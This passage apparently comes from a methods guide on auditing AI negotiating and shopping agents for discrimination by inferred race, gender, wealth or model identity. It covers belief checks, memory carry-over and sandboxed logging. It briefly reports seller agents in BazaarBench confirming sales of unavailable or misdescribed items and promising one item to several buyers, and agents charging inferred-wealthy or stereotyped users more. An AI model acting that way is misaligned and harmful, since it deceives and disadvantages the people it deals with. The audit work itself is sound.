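When a cue is indirect, the auditor needs to know what the agent inferred from it. A *belief check* is a question, asked outside the conversation, that measures who the agent thinks the counterpart is. The auditor asks a copy of the agent, as with the question about tests, but can do so in any round while the original negotiation continues.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. In some, the user stated their age, gender, race or social class at the start. In others, the user only mentioned six things stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The study tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1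 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with four kinds of belief check.

| Belief check | How it works | Result when users mentioned stereotyped items but stated no identity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The user asks, for example, "What is my race?" | No more than 2% of answers named the stereotyped group |
| Indirect question | The user asks for something that depends on identity, such as a story about their own culture | More mentions of the stereotyped group, for some groups and models |
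| Surprisal | The researchers measure how improbable the model finds each group as the end of "I think the race of this user is" | Stereotyped groups became significantly more probable in many cases |
| Probe | A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, predicts the group | For Gemma, "Asian" rose from 7.4% to 98.8% of predictions |

After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote its user a story about a festival with Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor who only asked the models directly about the user's identity would have concluded that they had inferred nothing.

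Stereotypes sometimes outweighed a stated identity. When users named one group as their own and then mentioned items associated with another, the probe for Gemma often predicted the stereotyped group. For users who had said they were white, for instance, it predicted the stereotyped group more often than "white". The probe for Llama matched the stated identity much more often, but it still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. If a laptop buyer says she is a woman and then talks about stereotypically male hobbies, an agent might therefore make her the offers it would make a man. An audit that recorded only the stated identity would miss this.

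In conversations with no stereotypes and no stated age, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to drift towards "child", an unlikely guess for someone asking where to buy water, so any probe result needs to be compared with one from a neutral conversation. Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders.

For most commercial agents, auditors are left with indirect questions. An auditor of the laptop agent could ask a copy of it to describe the buyer briefly for a colleague who will handle the pickup, or to estimate the most this buyer would pay. The estimate is especially useful because it measures the belief that should matter for the price. If the agent estimates $950 for Jamal and $880 for Greg after identical messages, it has inferred willingness to pay from the name, even if it would never describe Jamal as Black.

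### Separating a person from a topic

Indirect cues to a person's identity also add other content to the conversation. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five open models on pairs of five-turn conversations with the same structure. In one conversation, every user turn contained a cue associated with a race, gender or age group. In the other, neutral content replaced the cues. Both conversations ended with a request for five movies. There were 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

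The cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children did so in all five models, while cues associated with White users did so in none. The models may already respond to a user with no cues as they would to a White user. If so, comparing a buyer named Jamal with an unnamed buyer could produce nearly the same gap as comparing him with a buyer named Greg, but the auditor should test this before dropping either condition.

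Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a response to the person from a response to the topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get movies about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race, or because it is continuing the subject. This is less of a problem in bargaining, since a mention of miso soup might reasonably prompt a Japanese film but gives no reason to ask $30 more for a laptop. Cues with commercial content, such as a golf club membership, are still ambiguous because they also suggest wealth. The auditor can use several unrelated cues for each group and check whether the price gap appears with all of them.

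When conversations combined cues for two characteristics, such as race and age, the total shift in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. If prices behaved the same way, a dialect that costs a buyer $10 and a neighborhood that costs him $8 would together cost him $11 to $13, not $18. Prices might not follow this pattern, so an auditor who cares about buyers with both characteristics should test the combination directly.

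Leaving demographic cues out of the buyer's messages gives a better neutral baseline than telling the agent to ignore demographics. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, this instruction had little effect, and with Mistral-7B it sometimes moved the recommendations further towards the stereotype.

### Wealth in the inbox

The clearest evidence that agents act on inferred identity when money is involved comes from shopping. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 tests of 13 models acting as personal assistants. Each assistant recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programs to one of 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. The users made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the assistant could look up facts about them in a profile or read their email.

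Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With access to the full profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended wealthy users flights that cost on average $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and insurance that cost $284 more a month. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 and $122.

Removing the profile did not eliminate the gap, because the assistants could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the trip. The table shows the gap in flight prices.

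| What the assistant could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines only | Not significant | Not significant |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 |
| The whole inbox | $59 | $91 |
| The structured profile | $198 | $177 |

The gap was larger with two emails than with the whole inbox. When Gemini could open only two, it chose the two about finance in 97% of trials, and Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that reading more emails diluted the financial information. A cue may therefore have more effect in a short conversation than in a long one, so an auditor should vary how much ordinary conversation surrounds it.

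Hiding one cue can also leave others in place. When the researchers blocked users' financial details, the flight gap nearly disappeared. But when they blocked employment details, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40%, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details that remained. Similarly, a marketplace that hides buyers' surnames may still reveal their ethnicity to a seller agent through their messages.

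Two of the smallest models had flight gaps of only $13 and $14. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but did not use it, while Qwen3.5-2B looked it up in only 30.2% of trials. Prices alone could not have revealed this difference.

These results are weaker evidence about bargaining than the dollar figures suggest, because prices were fixed. Every user had the same 200 options in each category, and a given flight cost the same whoever bought it. The assistants recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users, who may well prefer business class. That preference doesn't justify the gap when the user asks for the cheapest option, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. With the same request, the gap was only about $20 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. The tests also differed from bargaining because the assistants worked for the person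 whose wealth they inferred, and each test was a single exchange. A seller agent has a more obvious reason than a shopping assistant to use a buyer's wealth, but an audit would have to test whether it does so over several rounds of haggling.

### Guessing whether the counterpart is an AI, and which one

An agent that isn't told which model a buyer runs on may or may not recognize it. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models an answer written by another model and asked which family it came from. The options were GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "Cannot Identify". The answers included math solutions, code, news summaries and responses to moral and political questions.

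Models did best with their own families. They chose the right family 33.8% of the time when the other model was old enough for its writing to be in their training data, and 14.9% of the time when it was newer. Random guessing among the six options would be right 17% of the time.

The evidence for self-recognition is weaker than it looks. On mathematics, GPT models identified GPT answers with an F1 score of 0.37. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses the right family or names it wrongly. Two of the nine models in the main test were GPT models, so with equal numbers of answers from each model, always answering "GPT" would score 0.36. In a follow-up test, GPT models scored almost zero for every other family, as they would if they habitually answered "GPT". Claude models did better, identifying GPT answers about as well as their own.

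A belief check about model identity should therefore count false alarms. If the laptop agent says that a buyer runs on the same model as itself in 70% of conversations where this is true, the auditor also needs to know how often it says this when it is false. The check should offer a "cannot tell" option, and the auditor should shuffle the order of the options, as Choi and colleagues did in one test, because models can favor certain positions in a list.

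Models that seldom recognize each other can still respond to a label that names the other model. Choi and colleagues had models answer the same question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once not knowing. In most pairings, the judge preferred the answer tailored to it. DeepSeek was an exception and did worse when it knew it would be judging itself. An audit that states model labels can therefore find a large effect that would rarely occur in a market where nobody states them. The auditor should find out whether real counterparts identify their models or the agent can look this up with its tools.

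Whether the counterpart is human may matter more. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic social psychology experiment in which people favor their own group even when the groups are meaningless. The study divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table, where columns that were better for one recipient were worse for the other. The study compared the choices agents made when the recipients came from different groups with those they made when both came from the same group.

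When everyone was an AI agent, the agents significantly favoured their own group in all three types of payoff table. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, this bias disappeared and the agents chose columns near the middle. The bias returned when agents were unsure whether their counterparts were really human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains them only if they believe a human is there. Alternatively, the word "human" may have made the models suspect a test of fairness. The recipients could not refuse or make a counteroffer, so the experiment measures generosity, not bargaining.

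In the laptop audit, a demographic swap could therefore give different results depending on whether the agent thinks the buyer is a person. An agent might be less careful with a buyer named Jamal if it thinks he is a shopping bot than if it thinks he is human. The auditor can run the name swap under three conditions, with the buyer described as human, as an AI assistant acting for someone of that name, or not at all. In the last condition, the auditor should use a belief check to find out what the agent assumed.

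### From beliefs to prices

Belief checks also help to interpret the size of a gap. Suppose some laptop buyers write in African American English and others send the same offers in standard English. The agent takes 60% of the first group and 10% of the second to be Black, and the first group pays $9 more on average. Since the dialect changed the agent's belief in only half of the negotiations, the effect of the belief itself could be twice as large:

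effect of the belief = price gap / difference in how often the agent holds the belief = $9 / (0.60 − 0.10) = $18

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It is valid only if the dialect affects the price solely through this belief. If the agent also infers a smaller budget from the dialect, or treats offers in that dialect as less definite, the $18 combines several effects.

The estimate is also only as accurate as the belief check. If the auditor had asked the direct question and the agent had named a race in 2% of one group's conversations and none of the other's, the same calculation would give $450, more than the $400 surplus. The auditor should report the $9 first, because it is what buyers who write in the dialect lose, and measuring it doesn't require a belief check.

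The auditor cannot safely discard the negotiations in which the agent misidentified the counterpart, for the same reason that they should keep the sales in which the agent suspected a test.

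## Repeated dealings and cumulative differences

Suppose Greg and Jamal each buy laptops for a small company from the same agent every month. If Jamal pays $10 more per sale, neither buyer is likely to notice, since $10 is 2.5% of the $400 surplus. Over a year the difference is $120, or more if the agent remembers what each buyer paid last time and bargains from there. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that audits usually test single incidents, such as one job search or one credit application, and so miss discrimination that accumulates.

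### Assigning names to whole series

To measure the accumulated difference, the auditor assigns each name to a whole series of sales, so that the agent deals with Jamal in all ten. If the auditor drew a new name for each sale while the agent kept its memory, how the agent treated Jamal in the sixth sale would depend partly on what had happened with Greg in the fifth.

Twenty series of ten sales give the auditor at most 20 independent results, not 200, because one bad sale can affect all the later ones in its series. The series are independent only if each has its own memory. If the agent keeps one file for all customers, what it learns from a customer named Greg can change how it treats one named Jamal. The auditor then needs a separate copy of the agent for each series.

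The buyer also has to stay the same in other respects. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), AI agents run a simulated business for a year and bargain repeatedly with the same suppliers. Each supplier keeps its character and reservation price, but every negotiation uses new random numbers. An auditor can set up the simulated counterparts used by Zhang and colleagues in the same way, with one price limit for the whole series.

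### What the agent remembers

The auditor should specify exactly what carries over from one sale to the next.

| What carries over | What the agent can learn from it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Everything both sides wrote | The identity cue appears many times |
| Summaries | Whatever the agent chose to note | The agent may describe identical buyers differently |
| Ratings | One number per buyer | The number hides the reasons for it |
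| Past prices | What the buyer has agreed to pay | An old gap can persist without the name |

Past prices are useful evidence for any negotiator. In *E-Commerce Bench*, an honest supplier never sells below its reservation price, so its reservation price can be no higher than the lowest price an agent has obtained. If Jamal paid the laptop agent $790 last month and Greg paid $780, those sales show that Jamal can pay at least $790 and Greg at least $780. An agent that ignored names from the second sale onward could therefore still charge Jamal more than Greg.

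The agents in *E-Commerce Bench* have to keep their own price records. When an agent writes its own notes, the auditor should save and compare them after identical scripted sales. If the agent writes "gives in quickly" about Jamal and "reasonable, good customer" about Greg, it has treated them differently before the second sale begins.

### The cumulative gap

The *cumulative gap* is the difference between identity conditions summed over a series. Write U(name, t) for the buyer's gain in episode t, meaning his limit minus the price, or zero if there is no deal. Over T episodes,

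cumulative gap = sum over t = 1, …, T of (E[U(Greg, t)] − E[U(Jamal, t)])

If both buyers buy every time, this equals the total of the price differences.

Suppose the agent's reaction to Jamal's name adds a fresh $10 to his price in every sale, and half of the previous sale's gap carries over through memory:

gap in this episode = $10 + 0.5 × gap in the previous episode

The gap is $10 in the first sale, $15 in the second and $17.50 in the third. It rises towards $20, where it would stay constant because half of it, $10, would carry over and each new sale would add another $10. Over ten sales, Jamal pays about $180 more than Greg, compared with $100 if nothing carries over. If 90% of the gap carried over instead of 50%, he would pay about $414 more.

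Memory can also shrink a gap. Suppose the agent guesses from the names that Jamal will pay more, and this guess adds $20 to his first price. As it deals with each buyer, it relies less on the name and more on what it has seen of him. If the initial guess counts for as much as the evidence from two sales, then after n sales

gap in the next episode = $20 × 2 / (2 + n)

| Episode | No carry-over | Half carries over | Agent learns about the buyer |
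|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $13.33 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $17.50 | $10.00 |
| 5 | $10.00 | $19.38 | $6.67 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $19.98 | $3.64 |
| Total over ten | $100 | $180 | $81 |

An audit of first sales would rank the learning agent worst of the three, although it costs Jamal the least over ten sales.

### Wiping and exchanging memory

In the half-carry-over example, the total gap is $180 with memory on. Wiping memory after every sale makes each episode a first meeting and reduces the total to $100, so memory adds $80 to the gap.

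Wiping the memory also changes how both sides bargain. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses a buyer and a carpet seller who each try to seem too stubborn to give in. Such a reputation doesn't work on an agent that forgets it, so a buyer can't get a better price next month by holding firm this month. Memory may also affect the agent's general attitude. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall eroded language models' intention to cooperate in repeated games. The auditor should therefore compare Greg with Jamal only within the same memory condition.

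*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) ran repeated games in which the models had no memory, the full history or only selected parts of it. An auditor who wants to know how a deployed agent behaves should test it with the memory it has in deployment.

The auditor can also exchange memories between the conditions. After five sales, the auditor copies the memory from a Greg series, replaces the name throughout and loads it for a sixth sale with Jamal, then does the reverse. In the half-carry-over example, the average prices in the sixth sale would be roughly:

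| Name in the sixth sale | Memory from a Greg series | Memory from a Jamal series |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | $780 | $790 |
| Jamal | $790 | $800 |

Changing the name adds $10 with either memory, which is the agent's present reaction to the name, and changing the memory adds another $10 with either name, which comes from the earlier sales. Wiping the memory cannot separate these two effects within a sixth sale, because it removes everything the agent knows about the buyer, including what it learned fairly. Exchanging prices or ratings is easy, but a transcript may contain remarks that make sense only for the original buyer, so the auditor has to read a sample of the edited transcripts.

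### How a record can reverse discrimination

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, modeled evaluators who score a worker's output one after another, seeing the worker's sex and earlier scores. Each score combines the quality the evaluator sees with the quality she expects from that group. For a first piece of work that looks equally good from a man and a woman,

first gap = w × (quality expected of men − quality expected of women) + distaste

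Here w is the weight the evaluator gives to her expectations, and distaste is what she deducts from women's work regardless of quality. The easier the work is to judge, the smaller w becomes. A gap that comes from expectations should therefore shrink when quality is obvious, while one that comes from distaste should remain.

A score is better evidence of ability when it was harder to earn. Suppose w is one half, and evaluators expect a quality of 6 from men and 4 from women. A man gets a score of 6 by showing work of quality 6, but a woman has to show work of quality 8. If all evaluators share the same expectations and know that they do, the gap between men and women shrinks as scores accumulate but never reverses. It can reverse if some evaluators expect the same from both sexes and know that others don't. They realize that a woman with a 6 may have had to do better work than a man with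 a 6, so they rate her higher.

The researchers tested this on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where users vote on each other's questions and answers and a reputation score appears next to each username. They opened 280 accounts, half with male names and half with female ones. They left 140 accounts new and built up the other 140 to at least 100 reputation points, which put them in the site's top quarter. Then they randomly reassigned the names on the experienced accounts, so that 35 male accounts became female and 35 female ones became male. The new names replaced the old ones on all past posts. The researchers posted an original mathematics question from each account and recorded the points it earned in a week. They used another 140 new accounts to post answers.

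| Post | Points for women | Points for men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question from a new account | 4.68 | 7.54 | Men +2.86 |
| Question from an experienced account | 7.01 | 3.85 | Women +3.16 |
| Answer from a new account | 4.60 | 3.22 | Not significant |

Each of the two differences on questions is slightly more than two standard errors, so neither is precise, but the 6-point swing between them is more than three standard errors. Men had no advantage on answers, which also points to beliefs rather than dislike, because the quality of an answer is less subjective than that of a question. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg conclude that biased beliefs drove the initial discrimination. They present their explanation of the reversal as one possibility, because other mistaken beliefs could also produce a reversal.

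The reversal doesn't make up for the earlier discrimination. In the model, a woman who had done exactly the same work as a man would have a lower reputation than him. She does better than men with the same record but still worse than men with the same ability.

### What carries over to AI agents

The researchers built up the accounts and then reassigned the names, which is the human equivalent of a memory exchange for an AI agent. The method suits AI agents well, but the prediction of a reversal probably applies to them less.

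Many people with different beliefs judged each record on the forum, whereas the laptop agent mostly reads records of its own past deals. If it has bargained harder with Jamal and accounts for this, it should infer that a past price of $780 took more effort from him than from Greg, and the gap should shrink. If it takes past prices at face value, it carries the old gap into new prices. Cosentino and colleagues' models did not reliably act on what they had inferred, so it would be optimistic to assume that an agent corrects for its own past behavior. A reversal is more plausible when the agent reads ratings from other sellers and treats them as possibly biased.

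The kind of event an agent records may matter too. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) studies labor markets in which employers learn about workers only by employing them. When employers learn mainly from failures, a little early discrimination grows into a large gap in lifetime earnings, even between groups of comparable ability. When they learn mainly from successes, the early discrimination can correct itself. If something similar holds for bargaining, an agent that notes only late payments and failed talks is riskier than one that notes successful deals. An auditor can test this by running the same series of negotiations with each kind of note.

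### Experiments that combine memory and identity

No published experiment appears to have run a series of AI negotiations with memory while swapping the counterpart's identity. Two studies combine memory with identity swaps, but not in bargaining.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split AI agents, usually eight at a time, into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents separate test decisions in which they could keep points for themselves, varying whether they saw the history and whether they saw the labels. The agents did not remember earlier tests, so one test could not affect the next. Because the agents in both groups shared a history, Chen treated the two groups together as a single observation.

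For GPT-4.1, the label alone gained a member of the agent's own group 1.6 points out of 10, and the history added another 4.8. The history effect grew with the number of rounds on most models. On some it reached its ceiling after two rounds, while on others it was still rising after ten or twenty. Its size also depended on the prompt's wording, and a plain-prose version eliminated the effect for GPT-4.1 mini.

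GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split points almost evenly when their history came from their own interactions. But when Chen gave Astra an invented history in which each group favored itself, it favored its own group by 5.6 points. Sonnet showed a similar bias, and Opus showed almost none. An agent selling laptops might treat Greg and Jamal alike through ten sales, then start discriminating after it inherits another seller's biased records. An auditor should therefore run some series that start with a biased memory.

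Chen also tested what happens when a group's reputation conflicts with an individual's record. The agent's group had favored its own members, but one member had been stingy towards the agent and one outsider had been generous. With the labels hidden, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models preferred the generous outsider, and the four smallest preferred the member of their own group. This is some evidence that capable agents learn about individuals, although a run of very generous or very stingy rounds is easier to interpret than a few laptop sales.

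After Chen hid the labels, the agents could still match each other's handles to the groups they had seen earlier. When Chen also changed the handles, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. An auditor who removes Jamal's name halfway through a series therefore also needs to replace his account number and anything else that links him to earlier sales.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested assistants on decisions such as predicting a person's salary percentile, changing only the person's demographic group. A simulated user asked ordinary questions over 100 turns, and the researchers rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include prejudiced asides. Every 20 turns, they ran the identity swaps with the memory in read-only mode, so the assistant could consult its memory but the tests did not change it. A negotiation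 audit can similarly insert a standard test sale at fixed points and then delete it from memory.

Ma and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Across 80 turns with the most prejudiced user, bias rose by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system and by 1.72 with another. An audit result may therefore change if a company keeps the same model but replaces its memory system. Bias stayed fairly stable in the GPT and Gemini models they tested. The prejudice came from the user's remarks, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent's own unfair decisions make its later ones worse.

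### Learning whom to trust

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether what an agent learns in one negotiation alters the next. Their experiment is not an identity audit, because nobody's name or group changed between conditions and one party really did behave worse than the others.

Five AI agents negotiated over a project with five issues, such as its budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for the talks to fail. The same five agents played 20 different games consecutively, and after each game they gave every other agent a trust score between 0 and 1. Only these scores carried over to the next game, not the transcripts. The researchers ran ten such series per condition and computed results for each series before averaging across series. They counted a game without a deal as zero surplus.

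By the fifth game of the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But giving agents the scores without advice on how to use them did not significantly raise their agreement rate in any condition. The table shows agreement rates for Grok 4.1 Fast in a setting with one hard bargainer, with a column for each way of calculating trust. Without any trust scores, the rate in this setting was 45.5%.

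| Condition | Formula based on the agent's feedback | Fixed rubric | Agent's own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without advice | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores, now with advice | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Advice from the start | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

The middle row shows a memory transfer, in which Sarker and colleagues gave agents with advice the trust scores that agents without advice had formed. The transfer alone produced most of the gain, so the agents without advice had already known whom to trust but had not used that knowledge. Advice with random scores was not significantly better than having no scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited much less from trust than Grok did, with one gain of 16 points and no significant change in the main setting.

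In an identity audit, an agent's memory can therefore be biased without biasing its prices. The agent might rate Jamal lower than Greg after the same conduct but ignore the rating when setting prices, until someone adds an instruction to "reward trusted customers". An auditor should measure both the ratings and the prices, and repeat the audit when the instructions change.

Ratings can also penalize a legitimate style of bargaining. When Gemini used the fixed rubric, most of its votes on proposals from distrusted parties were on those from honest hard bargainers, not the saboteur. If the laptop agent quotes Jamal a higher opening price and he pushes back harder, it could record him as difficult and treat him worse next time.

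### Counterparts who stop coming back

Jamal may also stop buying from the agent before the tenth sale, which can make the agent look fairer over time. Suppose the agent charges every Greg and half the Jamals $780, but charges the other Jamals $820, and those overcharged leave after four sales. The average gap is $20 in each of the first four sales. From the fifth sale on, the gap among continuing buyers is zero because only the Jamals who paid $780 remain. An auditor could easily mistake this for the agent learning to treat Jamal fairly.

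The cumulative gap avoids this if the auditor fixes the number of episodes beforehand and counts all of them for every series, including the sales that never took place. The size of the loss then depends on what the buyer does instead:

| Treatment of the missed sales | Average loss per Jamal series |
|---|---|
| The auditor compares only buyers who are still there | $80 |
| Buyers who leave pay $800 elsewhere | $140 |
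| Buyers who leave get no laptop | $740 |

In the last case, each buyer who leaves loses $40 in each of four sales and then Greg's full $220 gain in each of the other six, or $1,480 in all. Half the buyers named Jamal leave, so the average loss is $740. The auditor rarely knows what the buyer would find elsewhere, so the report should give the total under both assumptions and the share of buyers under each name who left. If the agent ends the relationship by refusing or ignoring the buyer, the auditor counts the missed sales the same way.

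Unequal exit can also produce a false reversal. If women who write weak questions give up sooner than men who do, the women who remain will be better on average, and evaluators may rightly favor them. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg checked for this by following the forum's users through up to ten posts. Women and men whose earlier posts had earned similar points were about equally likely to post again.

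That check suits their question but would understate the harm in an audit. If the agent treats Jamal worse and buyers leave when treated badly, Jamal will leave more often. Comparing only Gregs and Jamals who were treated equally would hide that difference, so the auditor should compare overall exit rates first.

The buyer's rule for leaving must be the same under both names, such as leaving after paying more than $810 twice in a row. If the buyer is a language model, the auditor should let it actually leave, not just ask whether it would. In one of Chen's scenarios, another group robbed and excluded the agent's group for five rounds, and a neutral third group was available. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never said they would leave their group, but when Chen let them give up 3 of their 10 points to switch, they always did.

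Some series are also worth running with a scripted buyer who always returns. They show how the agent would have kept treating the buyers named Jamal who left, which no adjustment to the other series can recover.

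## Agents with tools and agents in markets

So far the laptop agent has only exchanged messages with one buyer at a time. An agent that runs its owner's marketplace account also chooses which messages to answer, whose profile to look up and when to ask the owner. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* that personal agents such as Muse make many such intermediate judgments, and that small assumptions in them could add up. Buyers see few of these decisions, so the auditor has to record them.

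### What to log

| Action | What to record | Possible unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Which messages the agent answers, and in what order | The agent ignores Jamal |
| Lookup | Every search and page opened, with the result | It checks only Jamal's ratings |
| Request for proof | What it asks for, and what it does with the answer | Only Jamal has to show that he can pay |
| Waiting | The time between each message and the reply | Greg waits ten minutes and Jamal a day |
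| Referral to a person | When it asks the owner, and why | It passes Jamal's ordinary bids to the owner, who takes two days to reply |
| Memory | Every note, word for word | It writes "possible scammer" about one of two identical buyers |

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for such a log. It simulates a second-hand marketplace where AI agents buy and sell for their users. The agents can take 31 types of action, including opening a profile, requesting a photo, waiting and "ghosting" the other party. The log stores each action with its time, inputs and result, even when the platform blocks it. Blocked attempts matter because an agent that tries to report only Jamal has treated him differently, even if the platform blocks the report.

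A log also has to record what the agent failed to do. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested how the wording of a request affects agents that handle email and other office tasks. On one benchmark, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. It also lowered the rate of unwanted side effects from 8.9% to 4.8%, so an audit that counted only wrong actions would have found that formal requests got better service. On another benchmark, ungrammatical requests lowered the scores of three models by 9 to 17 points, a significant drop for two of them.

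Those requests came from the agent's own user. If a buyer's grammar has a similar effect, the laptop agent might do less for people who write English as a second language. To catch this, the auditor should list beforehand the steps the agent ought to take for every buyer, such as giving an answer, a price and a pickup time, and count the ones it skips.

### Equal prices and unequal access

Suppose the agent answers 90 of 100 messages from Greg and 70 of 100 from Jamal, and everyone it answers buys the laptop for $780. The price gap is zero, but the buyers' average gains differ:

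gain per inquiry = share answered × share of those who buy × (buyer's limit − price)

Greg gains $198 per inquiry and Jamal $154. The $44 difference is larger than the $31 price gap in the earlier example with reactive buyers.

Human markets have such gaps. In a project on ethnic discrimination in Israel, described in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, researchers sent 8,000 pairs of emails to Jewish sellers of used cars. One email in each pair came from a buyer with a Jewish first name and the other from a buyer with an Arab one. The response rate was 22% higher for the Jewish name. The researchers also varied the price the buyer suggested, and found that an Arab buyer who offered the full asking price got answers as often as a Jewish buyer who asked for 5% to 10% off. An auditor of an AI agent can use the same method to measure how much more a buyer named Jamal has to offer to get as many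 replies as one named Greg.

The access gap can be much larger than the price gap. In *The Visible Hand*, Doleac and Stein sold iPods through local classified ads across the United States, with photos that showed the product in a dark-skinned or light-skinned hand. Black sellers received 13% fewer responses and 17% fewer offers. Among sellers who got at least one offer, Black sellers' offers were only 2% to 4% lower. Presumably, buyers who were unwilling to deal with a Black seller made no offer, so the offers came from less biased buyers.

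The number of competitors also mattered. A University of Virginia news article on the study reports that Black and white sellers received the same number of offers in markets with at least 20 other recent iPod ads. Only 18% of the experiment's ads ran in such markets. An auditor should therefore keep the number of rival listings the same under every name, and test markets with many rival listings as well as markets with few.

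Two buyers may be treated unequally even if both complete a purchase at the same price. Wang and colleagues tested seller agents under ordinary instructions. In 15.4% of the sales these agents agreed to, both sides confirmed completion even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. The agents also sometimes promised one item to several buyers. If the laptop agent promises the same machine to Greg and Jamal at $780 each, the auditor needs to know which of them gets it.

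### A sandboxed audit

A *sandbox* is a closed copy of the agent's working environment, where its actions have consequences but cannot affect real people. An audit in one could work as follows:

1. The auditor builds a marketplace with working search, messages, profiles and payments.
2. The auditor fixes the tool results, so that the same lookup returns the same information after the same delay under every name.
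3. The auditor puts the identity cue in one known source, such as the buyer's profile page. Messages, search results and payment records show only a neutral account number.
4. The program logs every action, including failed ones.
5. After each run, the auditor checks whether and when the agent opened the profile.

The agent decides whether to open the profile before it can know whose it is, so it should open Greg's and Jamal's equally often, apart from chance. If it opens 50% of Jamal's profiles and 35% of Greg's over many runs, it is learning the name from another source. As a second check, the auditor can compare prices in runs where the agent never opened the profile, which should show no gap.

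As with a belief check, the auditor can use the opening rate to scale up a small gap. If the agent opens the profile in 40% of runs and Jamal pays $4 more on average over all runs, the gap among runs in which it opened the profile should be about $10. Here the auditor can safely examine those runs separately, because the agent decides whether to look before it sees the name. If an update made the agent open more profiles, the $4 average could rise without any change in the agent's bias. One of Priyanshu and colleagues' shopping assistants had a small wealth gap partly because it rarely looked.

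Even with fixed tool results, the agent can choose to read different things about each buyer. If it opens Jamal's profile and then searches for complaints about him, but never does so for Greg, that difference is part of how it treats Jamal. The sandbox only has to return equivalent results if the agent runs the same search about Greg.

The auditor can save the results of slow or expensive tool calls and reuse them. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, did this in a simulated market where AI agents hired each other for jobs such as data analysis. One task could take 15 minutes to execute, so they stored the output and reused it when the same combination of task, model tier and skills came up again. The agents still made every bidding, hiring and payment decision afresh.

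An exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses an action log to compare how often an agent acted against people, grouped by their recorded sex and by the sex the agent inferred. It then repeats the comparison among people with similar risk scores. An auditor of real customer logs needs that adjustment, but a sandbox audit doesn't because both buyers already have the same record. The exercise also suggests a useful test of the analysis, which is to run it on an artificial log where inferred sex has no influence on decisions. The disparity should then disappear.

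### Tool use and imitations of it

Many studies described as tests of agents never run a tool. In one condition of the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, the model can ask for another piece of information, but it receives nothing and decides anyway. Alexander and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a series of personas and had each choose between two actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The choices differed significantly between demographic groups in 506 situations.

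That number doesn't estimate how common bias is, because the researchers discarded situations with small differences and generated new ones up to three times. The study also gave the identity to the persona making the choice, so it doesn't show how an agent treats a counterpart.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gets a little closer to real tool use. It has models express hiring, lending and triage decisions as tool calls, which can then be compared with ordinary answers. But a tool call differs from an ordinary answer only in format unless it has consequences the agent has to deal with.

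A simulation can be real enough by that standard. In *BazaarBench* the photos are text descriptions and no money changes hands, but an accepted offer stays accepted and the other party responds to it. Imitation prompts take little effort to run, so an auditor could use them to find cues worth testing, but they cannot show whether the laptop agent takes longer to answer Jamal's next message after reading his profile.

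### When buyers compete

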